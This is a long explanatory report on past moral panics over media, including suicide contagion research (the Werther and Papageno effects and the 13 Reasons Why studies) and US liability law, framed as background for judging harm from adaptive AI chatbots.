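# Past moral panics over interactive media and what they predict about harm from AI that adapts to its users

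## Moral panics, causation and legal responsibility: the terms needed

In *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that the maker of Dungeons & Dragons was not at fault for selling the game without finding out each player's mental condition. Chatbot users, by contrast, often describe their mental condition in their messages to the product.

Critics have blamed novels, radio serials, comic books, television, video games and social media feeds for suicide, violence or addiction, and some families have sued the makers. Much of the alarm was exaggerated, and the makers mostly won in court. People who discount similar fears about chatbots (programs that converse in ordinary language and can adapt their replies to each user) often point to that record. Whether it supports them depends partly on which alarms it includes and partly on why the makers won.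 They often won for reasons that had little to do with whether their products were harmless.

### What makes an alarm a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave "moral panic" its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers. One newspaper editor called these youth groups' seaside disturbances in the 1960s "without parallel in English history". In Cohen's description, some condition, episode or group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The perceived threat then fades or changes, sometimes leaving new laws behind.

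The sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda turned this idea into five criteria for a moral panic. There must be heightened concern about a group's behaviour, hostility towards the group, and wide agreement that the threat is real. The concern must be greater than a realistic appraisal would support, which they call disproportionality. The episode must also be volatile, starting suddenly and perhaps subsiding just as fast. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thought the list left out soul-searching and the conviction that the behaviour is a symptom of some wider decline.

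Here, "moral panic" means public alarm about a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the evidence for it. Some critics object that nobody can measure disproportion. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, replies that these critics contradict themselves, since they also describe the American fear of LSD in the 1960s as proportionate. Goode's own rough, practical test is whether atrocity stories turn out to be false and whether people present rare bad outcomes as typical. In 1967 *Science* published a study that linked LSD to chromosome damage, and the news spread across the country. The detailed refutation of 1971 got far less attention.

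Sometimes it is easy to check a claim that a film contributed to a crime. In 1993, after two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler near Liverpool, the trial judge said violent videos might be part of the explanation. Newspapers focused on one horror film, *Child's Play 3*, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Cohen recounts that four months later a senior police inspector disclosed that checks on the boys' homes and on rental lists had found no sign that anyone had watched that film or anything like it.

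Cohen insisted that a moral panic can concern a real problem. The label means only that people have exaggerated the problem, either in itself or compared with more serious ones.

### Why the research keeps starting again

Hardly any parents worry about radio drama now, but in 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She likened their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The number of radios Americans owned had risen from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940.

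In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Orben (2020) uses Preston's study to introduce a four-stage cycle. People become worried about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the worry, benefit from it, and hand the search for answers to scientists. The scientists start nearly from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous medium. A newer technology then draws everyone's attention before the scientists have produced findings firm enough to guide policy.

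The account is distinctive in claiming that research starts over with each new medium. Early studies treat the medium as one thing and children as one audience, and test whether it directly causes the harm people fear. Later studies separate ages, temperaments and kinds of content, and allow that troubled children may seek out the medium. Film researchers were already considering age, gender and predisposition in 1933, but researchers on later media began again with the crude approach, and politicians acted on it. After the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency in 1954, legislators restricted what comics could contain, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

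Orben's complaint is that the evidence comes too late to use, not that the worries are empty. By the time a technology's unwanted effects are visible, people have arranged much of their lives around it, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. In a later report in *Science*, which the University of Cambridge summarised, Orben and a co-author extended the complaint from social media to AI and described research on digital harms as stuck in a "failing cycle".

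In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler looked for a psychological explanation for the shifting alarm by studying how people's own experience affects which technologies they think endanger the young. They explicitly made no claim about whether any of those technologies is actually dangerous.

### The selection problem

Explaining why people worry does not show whether they are right to. A list of past panics does not show this either, because observers can confidently call something a moral panic only after the feared harm has failed to appear or has turned out small. The label is almost always an outsider's, as Garland points out, and people in the middle of a panic would dispute it.

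People don't call an alarm a moral panic if it proves right. The worry about cigarettes, for instance, isn't called one. In the 1950s the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, a result that *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) uses as its opening example.

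Moral panics are exaggerated by definition, so the fact that 100 per cent of them were exaggerated is useless for forecasting. A forecaster needs the share of all alarms about new media that were exaggerated, which would require a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. Garland describes one alarm that dropped out of the sample of moral panics when it was investigated. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet. His investigation convinced him that the problem was real and neglected, and he wrote a warning instead.

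The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after the media publicise or portray a suicide. The name comes from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero takes his own life. Several authorities banned the book for fear of imitation. The evidence about the novel itself was mostly anecdotal, but the broader fear that some portrayals of suicide can lead to further deaths held up much better when researchers tested it on news reports two centuries later. This report includes the case because the alarm was partly right, and choosing only unfounded alarms would decide the conclusion in advance.

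### Base rates, self-selection and the two kinds of causation

Public alarm usually starts from individual cases, such as a teenager who played a game and then came to harm. Learning anything from such a case requires the base rate, which is how often the same outcome occurs in a comparable population, whether or not people use the medium. Suppose a game has a million teenage players, and 100 in every 100,000 teenagers enter hospital in a mental health crisis each year. Even if the game had no effect, 1,000 of its players would enter hospital every year, nearly three a day, so a reporter looking for cases would always find more.

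Now suppose that the true number among players is 1,490, about 50 percent more. Playing is then associated with harm, but this may be self-selection. Unhappy teenagers may take up the game more often than happy ones, in which case the game attracts people already at risk without adding to their risk. Random assignment would settle the question, but researchers cannot ethically expose people to something they suspect is seriously harmful. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that epidemiologists who study toxic substances have the same problem, so they mostly have to observe people without controlling how much each person receives. Green and colleagues call the possibility that exposed and unexposed people differ in other ways the "Achilles' heel" of observational studies.

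Suppose, though, that good studies rule out self-selection and the game did cause the extra 490 cases. That establishes general causation, meaning that the game can cause this harm. Whether it caused a particular person's harm is a separate question, called specific causation. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025), a chapter of a manual for US judges, notes that a medical expert may testify on either or both.

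A claimant in a civil case generally has to show that the game was more likely than not the cause. Of the 1,490 players in hospital, 1,000 would have been there anyway, so the chance that the game caused any one player's admission is 490 in 1,490, or 33 per cent. A claimant with only this evidence would probably lose, even though the game had put 490 teenagers in hospital. In general, if exposure multiplies the risk by R, the share of cases due to the exposure is (R − 1)/R, which is more than half only when R is more than 2. Some US courts therefore look for a study showing that exposure at least doubles the risk. Others accept a smaller increase if the claimant can rule out other causes.

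An average can also hide a small group whose risk is much higher. Green and colleagues cite an illustration in which a tenth of the population has a fivefold risk and everyone else has a 1.1-fold risk, which gives an average of 1.5-fold. The same illustration applied to the invented game works out as follows.

| Players | Number | Cases expected without the game | Actual cases | Share due to the game |
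|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 100,000 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Others | 900,000 | 900 | 990 | 9% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,490 | 33% |

A claimant who could prove they belonged to the vulnerable tenth would have a strong case, even though the same data would defeat almost everyone else's claim.

The calculation can also be wrong if the claimant differs from the people in the study, or if the exposure merely brought forward harm that would have happened later. It fails, too, when causes multiply each other's effects. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but together they raise it 50- to 60-fold. Suicide nearly always has several causes, and if a medium multiplied the risk from an existing depression, no calculation could divide the blame between the two.

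### What a claimant has to prove, and what can defeat the claim

Someone who sues a US media company for carelessness brings a negligence claim. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual damage. The duty is to take ordinary care against foreseeable injury, so the claim depends heavily on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable maker could have expected this kind of harm. Makers may also have to warn of dangers that they know about and their users do not.

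Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. This is difficult to apply to media because the rule covers only products, and in 1990 the Sixth Circuit could find no decision that extended it to words or pictures. This gives claimants a reason to describe an app as a badly designed device and companies a reason to describe it as speech.

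A careless maker may still avoid liability if there was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so extraordinary and unforeseeable that the law no longer holds the earlier party liable. Courts have traditionally treated suicide and intentional crimes by other people as superseding causes. The Sixth Circuit listed exceptions for suicide, including when a jailer knows that a prisoner is suicidal and fails to take precautions. A defendant may also be liable if the person who died was too delirious or insane to understand the act or resist the impulse. The jailer's liability depends on knowing a particular person's state and being responsible for that person, and makers of mass media have normally had neither that knowledge nor that responsibility.

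Defendants can also invoke free speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. This incitement test comes from a criminal case, but judges have also applied the idea to private lawsuits about books and broadcasts. The Sixth Circuit cited a 1981 California decision that barred a claim against the broadcaster NBC because the court found no incitement. The claimant had alleged that NBC knew of studies showing that susceptible viewers might imitate television violence. Entertainment companies hardly ever intend a crime, so a claimant who has to meet this test will almost always fail.

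Section 230, a 1996 US statute, shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. A platform can usually rely on it when a user posts something harmful. It does not cover content that the service itself creates, so whether it applies can depend on who counts as the author of a recommendation or a chatbot's reply.

A judge can end a case on any one of these grounds. The Sixth Circuit rejected the Dungeons & Dragons claim under Kentucky negligence law and did not decide the constitutional question on which the lower court had relied. So a maker's win in court is weak evidence that its medium was safe.

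### Fixed, interactive and adaptive media

Fixed media, such as a novel, a newspaper report or a television series, are the same for everyone. Interactive media, such as most video games, respond to the user's choices by set rules. Adaptive media change according to information gathered about the individual user. Examples include a social media feed that ranks posts by what the user has lingered over and a chatbot that draws on what the user has told it.

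Real products can fall into more than one category. A streaming service offers fixed series beside a row of suggestions that adapts to the viewer. Dungeons & Dragons came as printed booklets with tables for use with dice, but one of the players, the Dungeon Master, narrates the adventure and can adjust it to the people at the table. A friend made those adjustments, and the company did not learn of them.

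The grade of medium affects foreseeability, because the maker of an adaptive product may hold information about a user that no novelist or publisher ever had. It also affects how useful an average risk is. The invented game gave everyone much the same exposure, so the average was informative. Two users of an adaptive product can receive quite different material, and a user's distress may shape what that user receives, for better or worse. Even a sound average would then be a poor guide to the risk either user faces.

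Two questions apply to every case. Which evidence of harm remained after researchers accounted for base rates and self-selection? Which legal test determined whether the maker was liable for that harm?

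## News reports of suicide and the deaths that follow them

Goethe believed that his novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* had led to deaths. Forty years after it appeared, he recalled that friends had thought they should turn the poetry into real life, and that what a few people did at first later spread to the general public.

The evidence for this is thin. No reliable suicide figures survive from the German states of the 1770s, so we can't check whether deaths rose. Only scattered letters, diaries and newspaper items remain. People usually blamed the novel because someone had found a copy near the person who died, but the book was a bestseller, and plenty of unhappy young people would have owned one whether or not it affected them. German-language newspapers printed far more about the supposed epidemic than about particular deaths, and several of the deaths they did connect with the novel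 happened a century after it came out. A writer named Heidecke remarked in 1783 that everyone had expected many young people to die each year and that not one had. But a newspaper announced in 1777 that it was withholding further cases to spare the families, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that there were few deaths.

In 1897 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim concluded that imitation might affect a few people close to a death but could not change a national suicide rate. He thought publicity at most brought forward deaths that would have happened anyway. Researchers largely did not pursue the question further for the next 80 years. Motto was an exception, reasoning in 1967 that suicides should fall during newspaper strikes, but a study of seven cities that had had such strikes did not support the idea.

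### Phillips's comparison of expected and observed deaths

The sociologist David Phillips named the Werther effect and produced the first national evidence for it in *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (1974). He compared suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 with monthly counts of suicides in the United States.

Phillips estimated how many suicides there would have been without each story by averaging the figures for the same month in the year before and the year after. Averaging the two neighbouring years removes the effect of the season and of any steady trend. One story concerned Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader who died at the start of November 1965. There were 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, so the expected figure for November 1965 was 1,652. The actual figure was 1,710, an excess of 58. If a story ran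 after the 23rd, Phillips looked at the following month instead. If a comparison month also had a front-page suicide, he used another year.

The argument rests on the whole series of cases, because 58 extra deaths in one month mean little when the monthly total often varies by about 40 through chance alone. Suicides rose above the expected number in 26 cases and fell below it in 7. If the stories had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the probability of 26 or more rises would be 0.00066, or about 1 in 1,500. Over the month of the story and the month after it, Phillips counted 2,034 more deaths than expected, an average of 58 per story.

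Phillips then looked for patterns that ought to appear if the publicity had caused the extra deaths. Suicides did not rise in the month before a story. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98 per cent of the extra deaths occurred in that month. When it ran in the second half, only 47 per cent did, and the rest occurred in the next month. Phillips also sorted the stories into five groups by how many days they stayed on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, then the most popular daily in the country. The rise was larger in each successive group. Five groups can fall in 120 orders, so the probability of getting this one by chance is 1 in 120.

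He also looked at suicides in England and Wales. They fell by an average of 2.7 per cent after stories that ran on American front pages but not in the *Daily Mirror*, and rose by 13.5 per cent after the two stories that the *Mirror* put on its front page, though two stories are very little evidence.

To test whether readers were grieving rather than imitating, Phillips looked at suicides after the deaths of eight US presidents, who were far better known and more admired than most of the people in his sample. Suicides rose after five of the deaths and fell after three, which is about what we would expect by chance.

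### The early critics

Comparing a month with the same month in the years before and after removes a steady trend, but not the effect of a recession that comes and goes. Wasserman, in *Imitation and Suicide* (1984), suspected that prominent suicides were more common in bad economic years, when suicides in general were also more common. When Wasserman extended the series to 1977 and controlled for season, war and the average length of unemployment, the overall link between front-page stories and national suicides disappeared, but the national rate still rose significantly in the month after a celebrity's suicide.

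Other critics argued in 1985 that the whole pattern was an artefact of the death statistics, the timing of the events and the methods of analysis. A narrower criticism was that months with high expected death counts also tend to have high observed counts, so researchers should remove that relationship before testing for an effect of publicity. In 2005 the psychologist Hittner did so with data from two classic articles and found only partial support for the effect.

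The evidence on television news was less stable. In *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), Phillips and Carstensen examined 38 stories on American national television between 1973 and 1979. In the week after these stories, 1,666 teenagers died by suicide, compared with an expected 1,555, and the increase was greater when more networks carried the story. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky extended the data to 1984 in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides* (1988). They found that teenage suicides fell after such broadcasts between 1981 and 1984. With the five additional years of data, there was no significant association, although the 1986 result had seemed statistically firm and had included a dose effect.

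By 2005 the sociologist Steven Stack had gathered 419 findings from 55 studies for *Suicide in the media*, and only 36 per cent of the findings showed a rise in suicides. The odds of finding a rise were about five times higher in studies that dealt with entertainers or politicians. This agrees with Wasserman, but counting how many findings showed a rise gives a small, poor study the same weight as a large, careful one, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

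### The 2020 meta-analysis

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of the size of the effect. It pools the results of separate studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It includes only studies that compared suicide deaths, not attempts or suicidal thoughts, before and after non-fictional reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. This rules out studies of fiction, such as the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. It also excludes studies that duplicated each other's data, studies of newly emerging suicide methods, and studies that looked only at a subgroup such as teenagers, because a researcher who finds no effect in the whole population can keep searching subgroups until one shows an effect.

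Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found 31 qualifying studies among 1,496 separate references, covering deaths from 1947 to 2016 in Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. They judged 20 of the studies to have a moderate risk of bias and 11 a serious risk, and they based their main results on the 20. No study had a low risk, mostly because something else might have changed at the same time as the coverage.

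| What the media reported | Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |

A rate ratio of 1.13 means 13 per cent more deaths than expected. The typical follow-up was 28 days for the two celebrity results and one day for general reporting.

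The United Kingdom recorded 6,507 suicides in 2018, or about 542 a month. A 13 per cent rise would mean about 70 more deaths in the month after a celebrity's suicide, according to the University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020). The confidence interval for that rise gives a range of roughly 43 to 98 more deaths.

That calculation uses an average that may not describe any particular celebrity, because results varied widely between studies. An estimated 83.5 per cent of that variation was more than chance would produce, according to a statistic called I². Some of the difference depended on who had died. Suicides rose by 17 per cent in the studies of entertainers and by 8 per cent in the others, which included regional politicians whom most of the public had probably never heard of. After the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, suicides in the United States were up by almost 10 per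 cent over five months, a much longer period than most of these studies covered.

Thirteen per cent may also be too high. There were fewer studies with small or null findings than one would expect, which suggests that some researchers found nothing and did not publish. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, on South Korea, notes that researchers often choose which celebrities to study without giving their criteria, and may choose the ones whose deaths seemed to have had the most impact. Researchers who studied 109 celebrity suicides in Japan from 1989 to 2010 found an immediate rise of 4.7 per cent, according to *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (2021). Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that their own estimate fell to 10 per cent when they added the studies with a serious risk of bias, and also when they instead kept only one of the three studies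 about Robin Williams. In both cases the confidence interval stayed well above zero. The evidence for a modest rise after celebrity suicides therefore seems secure, though the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

The result for general reporting does not rule out harm. It is the change in suicides for each additional article, and a big story produces many articles. If the effects multiply, ten extra articles would go with a rise of 2 per cent at the central estimate, with an interval from a fall of 3 per cent to a rise of about 8 per cent. The five studies also combined every sort of article about suicide, from lurid accounts of a death to interviews with people who had recovered, so the effects of harmful and protective reports could have cancelled out.

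All of these studies compare the period after a report with the period before it or with a trend. None of them randomly assigned people to read the news, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say that they cannot test causality with their data.

### Why deaths might rise

News reports of suicide may lead to further deaths through three proposed mechanisms, which could all operate together. Readers may identify with the person who died. They may learn about a method or find that it comes to mind more readily. Heavy coverage may also make suicide seem a normal response to trouble.

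Identification would explain why entertainers' deaths have larger effects than those of other celebrities. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) adds some evidence from South Korea, where daily figures from 2005 to 2018 showed suicides rising by 16.4 per cent within a day of the reports. People reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own gender. Phillips's original sample fits this explanation less well, because most of the people in it were little known before they died and many had been in trouble with the law. If Wasserman was right that only celebrities' suicides had an effect, the sample no longer counts against the explanation, but a good part of what Phillips thought he had shown is wrong.

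The 30 per cent rise in deaths by the reported method is the main evidence that information about methods matters. Total suicides also rise, so the increase can't consist only of people who would have died anyway using a different method. If a celebrity's method ordinarily accounts for a quarter of the 542 British deaths a month, a 30 per cent rise would add about 41 deaths by that method, and the other 29 of the 70 extra deaths would have happened in other ways. This split is only illustrative because the two estimates come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that learning about a method doesn't explain all the extra deaths.

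The evidence for normalisation is less direct. Experiments and surveys with individuals have found worse mood and more suicidal thoughts after exposure to such reports, especially among people who had considered suicide before. Stack also found that studies of stories stressing a negative view of suicide hardly ever reported a rise. Both findings are consistent with the idea that coverage can make suicide seem more or less acceptable, but neither measures a change in what people regard as normal.

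Hoffman and Bearman (2015), in *Bringing Anomie Back In*, offer a rival explanation that does not involve imitation. They argue that most celebrity suicides are just exceptional events, and that other exciting events, welcome or unwelcome, have similar effects on the daily suicide rate. On this view, which goes back to Durkheim, anything that disrupts ordinary life can weaken the norms that keep people stable. If disruption causes the additional suicides, more careful wording in newspapers would save few lives.

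In *Anomie or Imitation?*, Lutter, Roex and Tisch tested the disruption and imitation theories using data from 34 OECD countries between 1960 and 2014. The disruption theory predicts that suicides will rise after any unexpected celebrity death, because all such deaths are a shock. They found a rise after celebrity suicides but none after other unexpected celebrity deaths. Phillips's data on eight presidents had supported the same conclusion, but were much thinner. The evidence therefore currently favors imitation, at least for celebrities.

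*Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, 2018) reviewed 56 studies of newspapers, the vast majority of which found an association between coverage and suicidal behaviour, and concluded that heavier coverage of a death went with a larger increase. This dose effect makes coincidence less likely, but editors give the most space to the deaths that people care most about, and those deaths might have affected the public strongly even with less coverage. Separating the effect of the coverage from the effect of the death itself requires changing the coverage.

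### The Vienna guidelines

Suicides on the Vienna subway had increased sharply since 1984, and newspapers had reported them dramatically. In 1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention drew up guidelines for journalists and began discussions with the press. The newspapers agreed to stop reporting these cases, and coverage changed almost at once.

Suicides on the Vienna subway fell by 75 per cent in the second half of 1987 and stayed down for five years, according to *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994). The figure of more than 80 per cent that is also cited comes from *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, 1998), which counted suicides and attempts together.

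The result is impressive because the change in coverage was abrupt and was prompted from outside, not by an earlier fall in deaths. Still, it comes from one city with no comparison group. Deaths on a single transport system are few enough for percentages to swing widely, and the association stepped in after an unusually bad period, when some fall was likely anyway. Those factors alone are unlikely to explain five years of lower numbers. There is also little sign that the deaths simply moved elsewhere, since Austria's overall suicide rate, which had been rising slowly, began a long decline in the same year. Many things affect a national rate, however, and it would be rash to credit the newspapers with all of that decline.

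The Austrian press mostly kept silent about suicides, which is not an option when a famous person dies. Guidelines elsewhere, including those of the World Health Organization, therefore focus on how to report a suicide. Under these guidelines, journalists should not glorify a suicide, describe the method or keep returning to the same death. They should also say that suicide is preventable and where to find help. In Britain, for instance, anyone can call Samaritans free at any hour on 116 123, and people in the United States can call 988.

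Guidelines can change how journalists report suicide. *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* examined 988 articles from 12 Canadian publications and found that reporting improved after the Canadian Psychiatric Association issued its guidelines in 2009. But outlets don't always comply, and many departed from the recommendations when they covered Robin Williams's death.

### The Papageno effect

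Some reports might also do good. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories of people who came through a crisis. It is named after the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, who despairs of finding love and intends to end his life until three boys remind him that he has another way forward.

The term "Papageno effect", for media coverage that may help prevent suicide, comes from *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010). In that study, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues coded the content of 497 media items and compared it with the suicides that followed. Items that described a method were associated with increases in suicide, and items about people coping with a crisis were associated with decreases. The study made it possible to ask which kinds of coverage were dangerous, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked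 whether coverage was dangerous at all.

Hawley and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a larger scale, with 6,367 articles. They classed an article as potentially harmful if it described a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide together with the method. An article was potentially protective if it offered something such as an alternative to suicide and did not describe any suicidal behaviour. Suicides trended upward after harmful articles and downward after protective ones, with a dose effect.

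The evidence that stories of recovery reduce suicides is weaker than the evidence that reports of suicide increase them. Researchers can compare the weeks before and after a celebrity's suicide, but stories of recovery aren't tied to a sudden event that would allow the same comparison. Editors may also be more willing to run hopeful articles when there is no prominent suicide to report, so the absence of harmful coverage could account for some of the fall in suicides.

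Research has also looked for harm beyond the month after a death. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* (Mestas and Arendt, 2023) analysed 14,638 articles from across a century and found that low-quality reporting predicted rises in the annual suicide rate. This is weaker evidence than a rise within days, because so much else changes over a year, but it suggests that the effect is not limited to modern celebrity. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026), a hypothesis paper about imitation in another kind of violence, still treats suicide as the best-established imitation effect, based on literature searches up to September 2026.

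Social media make exposure much harder to measure than it was in Phillips's day, when a researcher could count front pages. David Gunnell, who co-wrote an editorial with Lucy Biddle on the 2020 meta-analysis, points out that people repost news of a celebrity's death and comment on it, so the same user may see the story many times, along with comments that no editor has checked. A reader can also go straight from the news to pages with detailed information about a method. Visits to one such page rose sixfold on the day the details of a British television presenter's death came out. Gunnell thinks this probably contributes to the rise in deaths but says its effect is not easy to quantify.

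### Why newspapers got guidelines and not damages

Seventy extra deaths in a month would be a serious charge against most products, but a family might still lose a case against a newspaper. The first obstacle is proving that the coverage probably caused their relative's death. With a 13 per cent rise, 612 people die in the British example, and 542 of them would have died anyway. The chance that the coverage made the difference for any one of them is therefore 70 in 612, or about 11 per cent. For a death by the reported method it is 23 per cent, still far below the 50 per cent that a civil claimant has to exceed.

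The risk was probably much higher for readers who were already thinking about suicide, but the 2020 meta-analysis left out subgroup studies, so it does not estimate their risk. A claimant from that group would need such an estimate, and would also have to show how much one newspaper contributed when every outlet had carried the story.

Even a claimant who proved causation would still face the usual obstacles of duty of care, superseding cause and, in the United States, free speech. A newspaper does not know a particular reader's state of mind, and truthfully reporting a death is far from inciting anyone to imitate it. Journalists also have a duty to inform the public, which Hawley weighs against the known risks, and few people would want a judge to decide whether a newspaper may report how a public figure died.

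Guidelines avoid nearly all of this. When an editor removes the description of a suicide method, no reader sees it, so nobody needs to work out which readers were in danger or which deaths the description would have contributed to. But the editor is free to leave it in. Journalists in several countries have resisted the guidelines, arguing that the evidence was not compelling enough to change how they report. Gunnell and Biddle accept that press freedom is fundamental, but they concluded from the 2020 figures that some aspects of reporting need regulation. Ha and Yang want rules that also cover the newer media where young people get their news.

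## The series 13 Reasons Why and the lawsuit over Netflix's recommendations

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. The drama is about a 17-year-old girl who has died by suicide and left recordings for the people she partly blames. Suicide prevention organisations immediately objected that the series ignored media guidelines on suicide by showing the death explicitly and making asking for help look futile. Netflix added stronger warnings that May and eventually cut the scene. By then researchers had reported a rise in youth suicides after the release. In 2021 the family of a girl who had died sued Netflix, arguing that its recommendation system had steered vulnerable children towards the series.

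### Why fiction is harder to study than news

Phillips knew the day each suicide reached the front page. Researchers could once date viewers' exposure to a broadcast drama almost as precisely. When the BBC's hospital drama *Casualty* featured a suicide attempt in 1996, most viewers saw it the same evening, so a research team could compare cases at 49 British hospital departments in the three weeks before the episode with those in the three weeks after.

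People can watch a streamed series on the night of its release or six months later. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues point out in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (2021) that this may lead researchers to underestimate the effect of streamed fiction. Publicity makes it even harder to date viewers' first exposure, because Netflix had been showing a trailer since 1 March.

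Netflix did not publish viewing figures, so Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used 1.4 million tweets and 26,000 Instagram posts as a substitute. Of the Twitter users who mentioned the series between April and June, 84 per cent first did so in April. These posts show when people discussed the series, but not who watched it. None of the national studies could establish whether the young people who died had seen any of it.

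### The rise in April 2017

*Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) examined monthly US suicide rates from 2013 to 2017 for people aged 10 to 17, 18 to 29 and 30 to 64. It used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a model to the months before an event, projects it forward, and treats the gap between the projection and the actual figures as the event's effect.

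Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 28.9 per cent higher than expected from the season and the existing upward trend, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9 to 53 per cent. It was the highest monthly rate in the five years. Neither older group showed a significant rise. The rise was 35 per cent among boys and a non-significant 15 per cent among girls, although Bridge and colleagues had expected girls to be particularly affected.

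They also used the figures up to February 2017 to make a forecast, from which they estimated 195 additional deaths between April and December. The published confidence interval, 168 to 222, is much too narrow. It matches the interval for a simple count of 195, but 195 is the difference between about 1,346 actual deaths and 1,151 forecast ones. Even if the forecast were perfect, chance variation in the actual total could change that difference by about 72 in either direction. Only 58 of the 195 deaths fell in April. The other 137 were spread over the next eight months, although interest in the series on social media was negligible after June.

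The 2019 study by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues used data from a longer period, starting in 1999, and a slightly older group, aged 10 to 19. They estimated 94 additional deaths from April to June, a rise of 13.3 per cent (interval 5.5 to 21.1 per cent). The rise was 12.4 per cent among boys and 21.7 per cent among girls, and they found no significant change among people aged 20 or over. Both studies found a rise in youth suicides, but their results for girls differ. Because they analysed largely the same deaths, the second study does not independently confirm the first.

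### How the choice of trend changes the answer

All these estimates depend on how many deaths there would have been without the series, which nobody can observe. Youth suicide in the United States had been rising since 2008, and the rate among males aged 15 to 19 rose 20 per cent between 2016 and 2017. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, argued that Bridge et al. wrongly attributed this general increase to the series because their forecast for 2017 was almost flat.

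A modest error in the forecast would greatly change the estimated excess. If the true level was 10 per cent above the forecast, the expected number of deaths rises from 1,151 to 1,266 and the excess falls from 195 to 80. If it was 17 per cent above, the excess disappears. But the 20 per cent increase among young males doesn't prove that the forecast was this far off, because the 2017 figure includes the months after the release and would therefore include any effect of the series.

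Romer reanalysed the same monthly rates for 10- to 17-year-olds. He first removed the long-term trend, using a curve for boys and a straight line for girls. For boys, he then removed the tendency of each month's rate to depend on the rates of the two months before it. Finally, he tested whether what remained was unusually high in April 2017.

In April, the suicide rate among boys was up by 0.173 deaths per 100,000, more than a third of their average monthly rate before the release. But it had been just as high in March, when the series was available only on the last day. Among girls, the rate rose by 0.073 in April, about a third of their much lower average, and had not risen in March. The increase among girls was not statistically significant, but Romer considered it a more plausible sign of imitation than the rise among boys, since the story is about a girl.

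Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that they had accounted for both trend and seasonal variation, while Romer had ignored seasonal variation. They noted that Romer had reproduced the April rise among boys, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. They attributed the March rise to the trailers. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that their forecast could follow only a linear trend, and that Google searches about suicide had not noticeably increased before 6 April.

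The trailers are a weak explanation, because if they did as much harm as the series, the explicit scene that critics objected to can hardly have mattered. But Romer's method is also biased, because it fitted the trend to all 60 months, including the nine after the release, so the trend would have absorbed part of any lasting effect. Bridge and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their forecast only on the earlier months.

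The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Bridge and colleagues used homicides as a control, and these hardly changed, which makes a general rise in violence unlikely but doesn't exclude other causes of youth suicide. Suicides among 18- to 29-year-olds rose by 7 per cent in April, which was not statistically significant. If whatever caused that rise also affected teenagers, the increase left to explain falls from 29 to about 20 per cent, with an interval, by a rough calculation, of −1 to 46 per cent. But young adults could also watch the series, so this comparison may subtract some of the series' effect.

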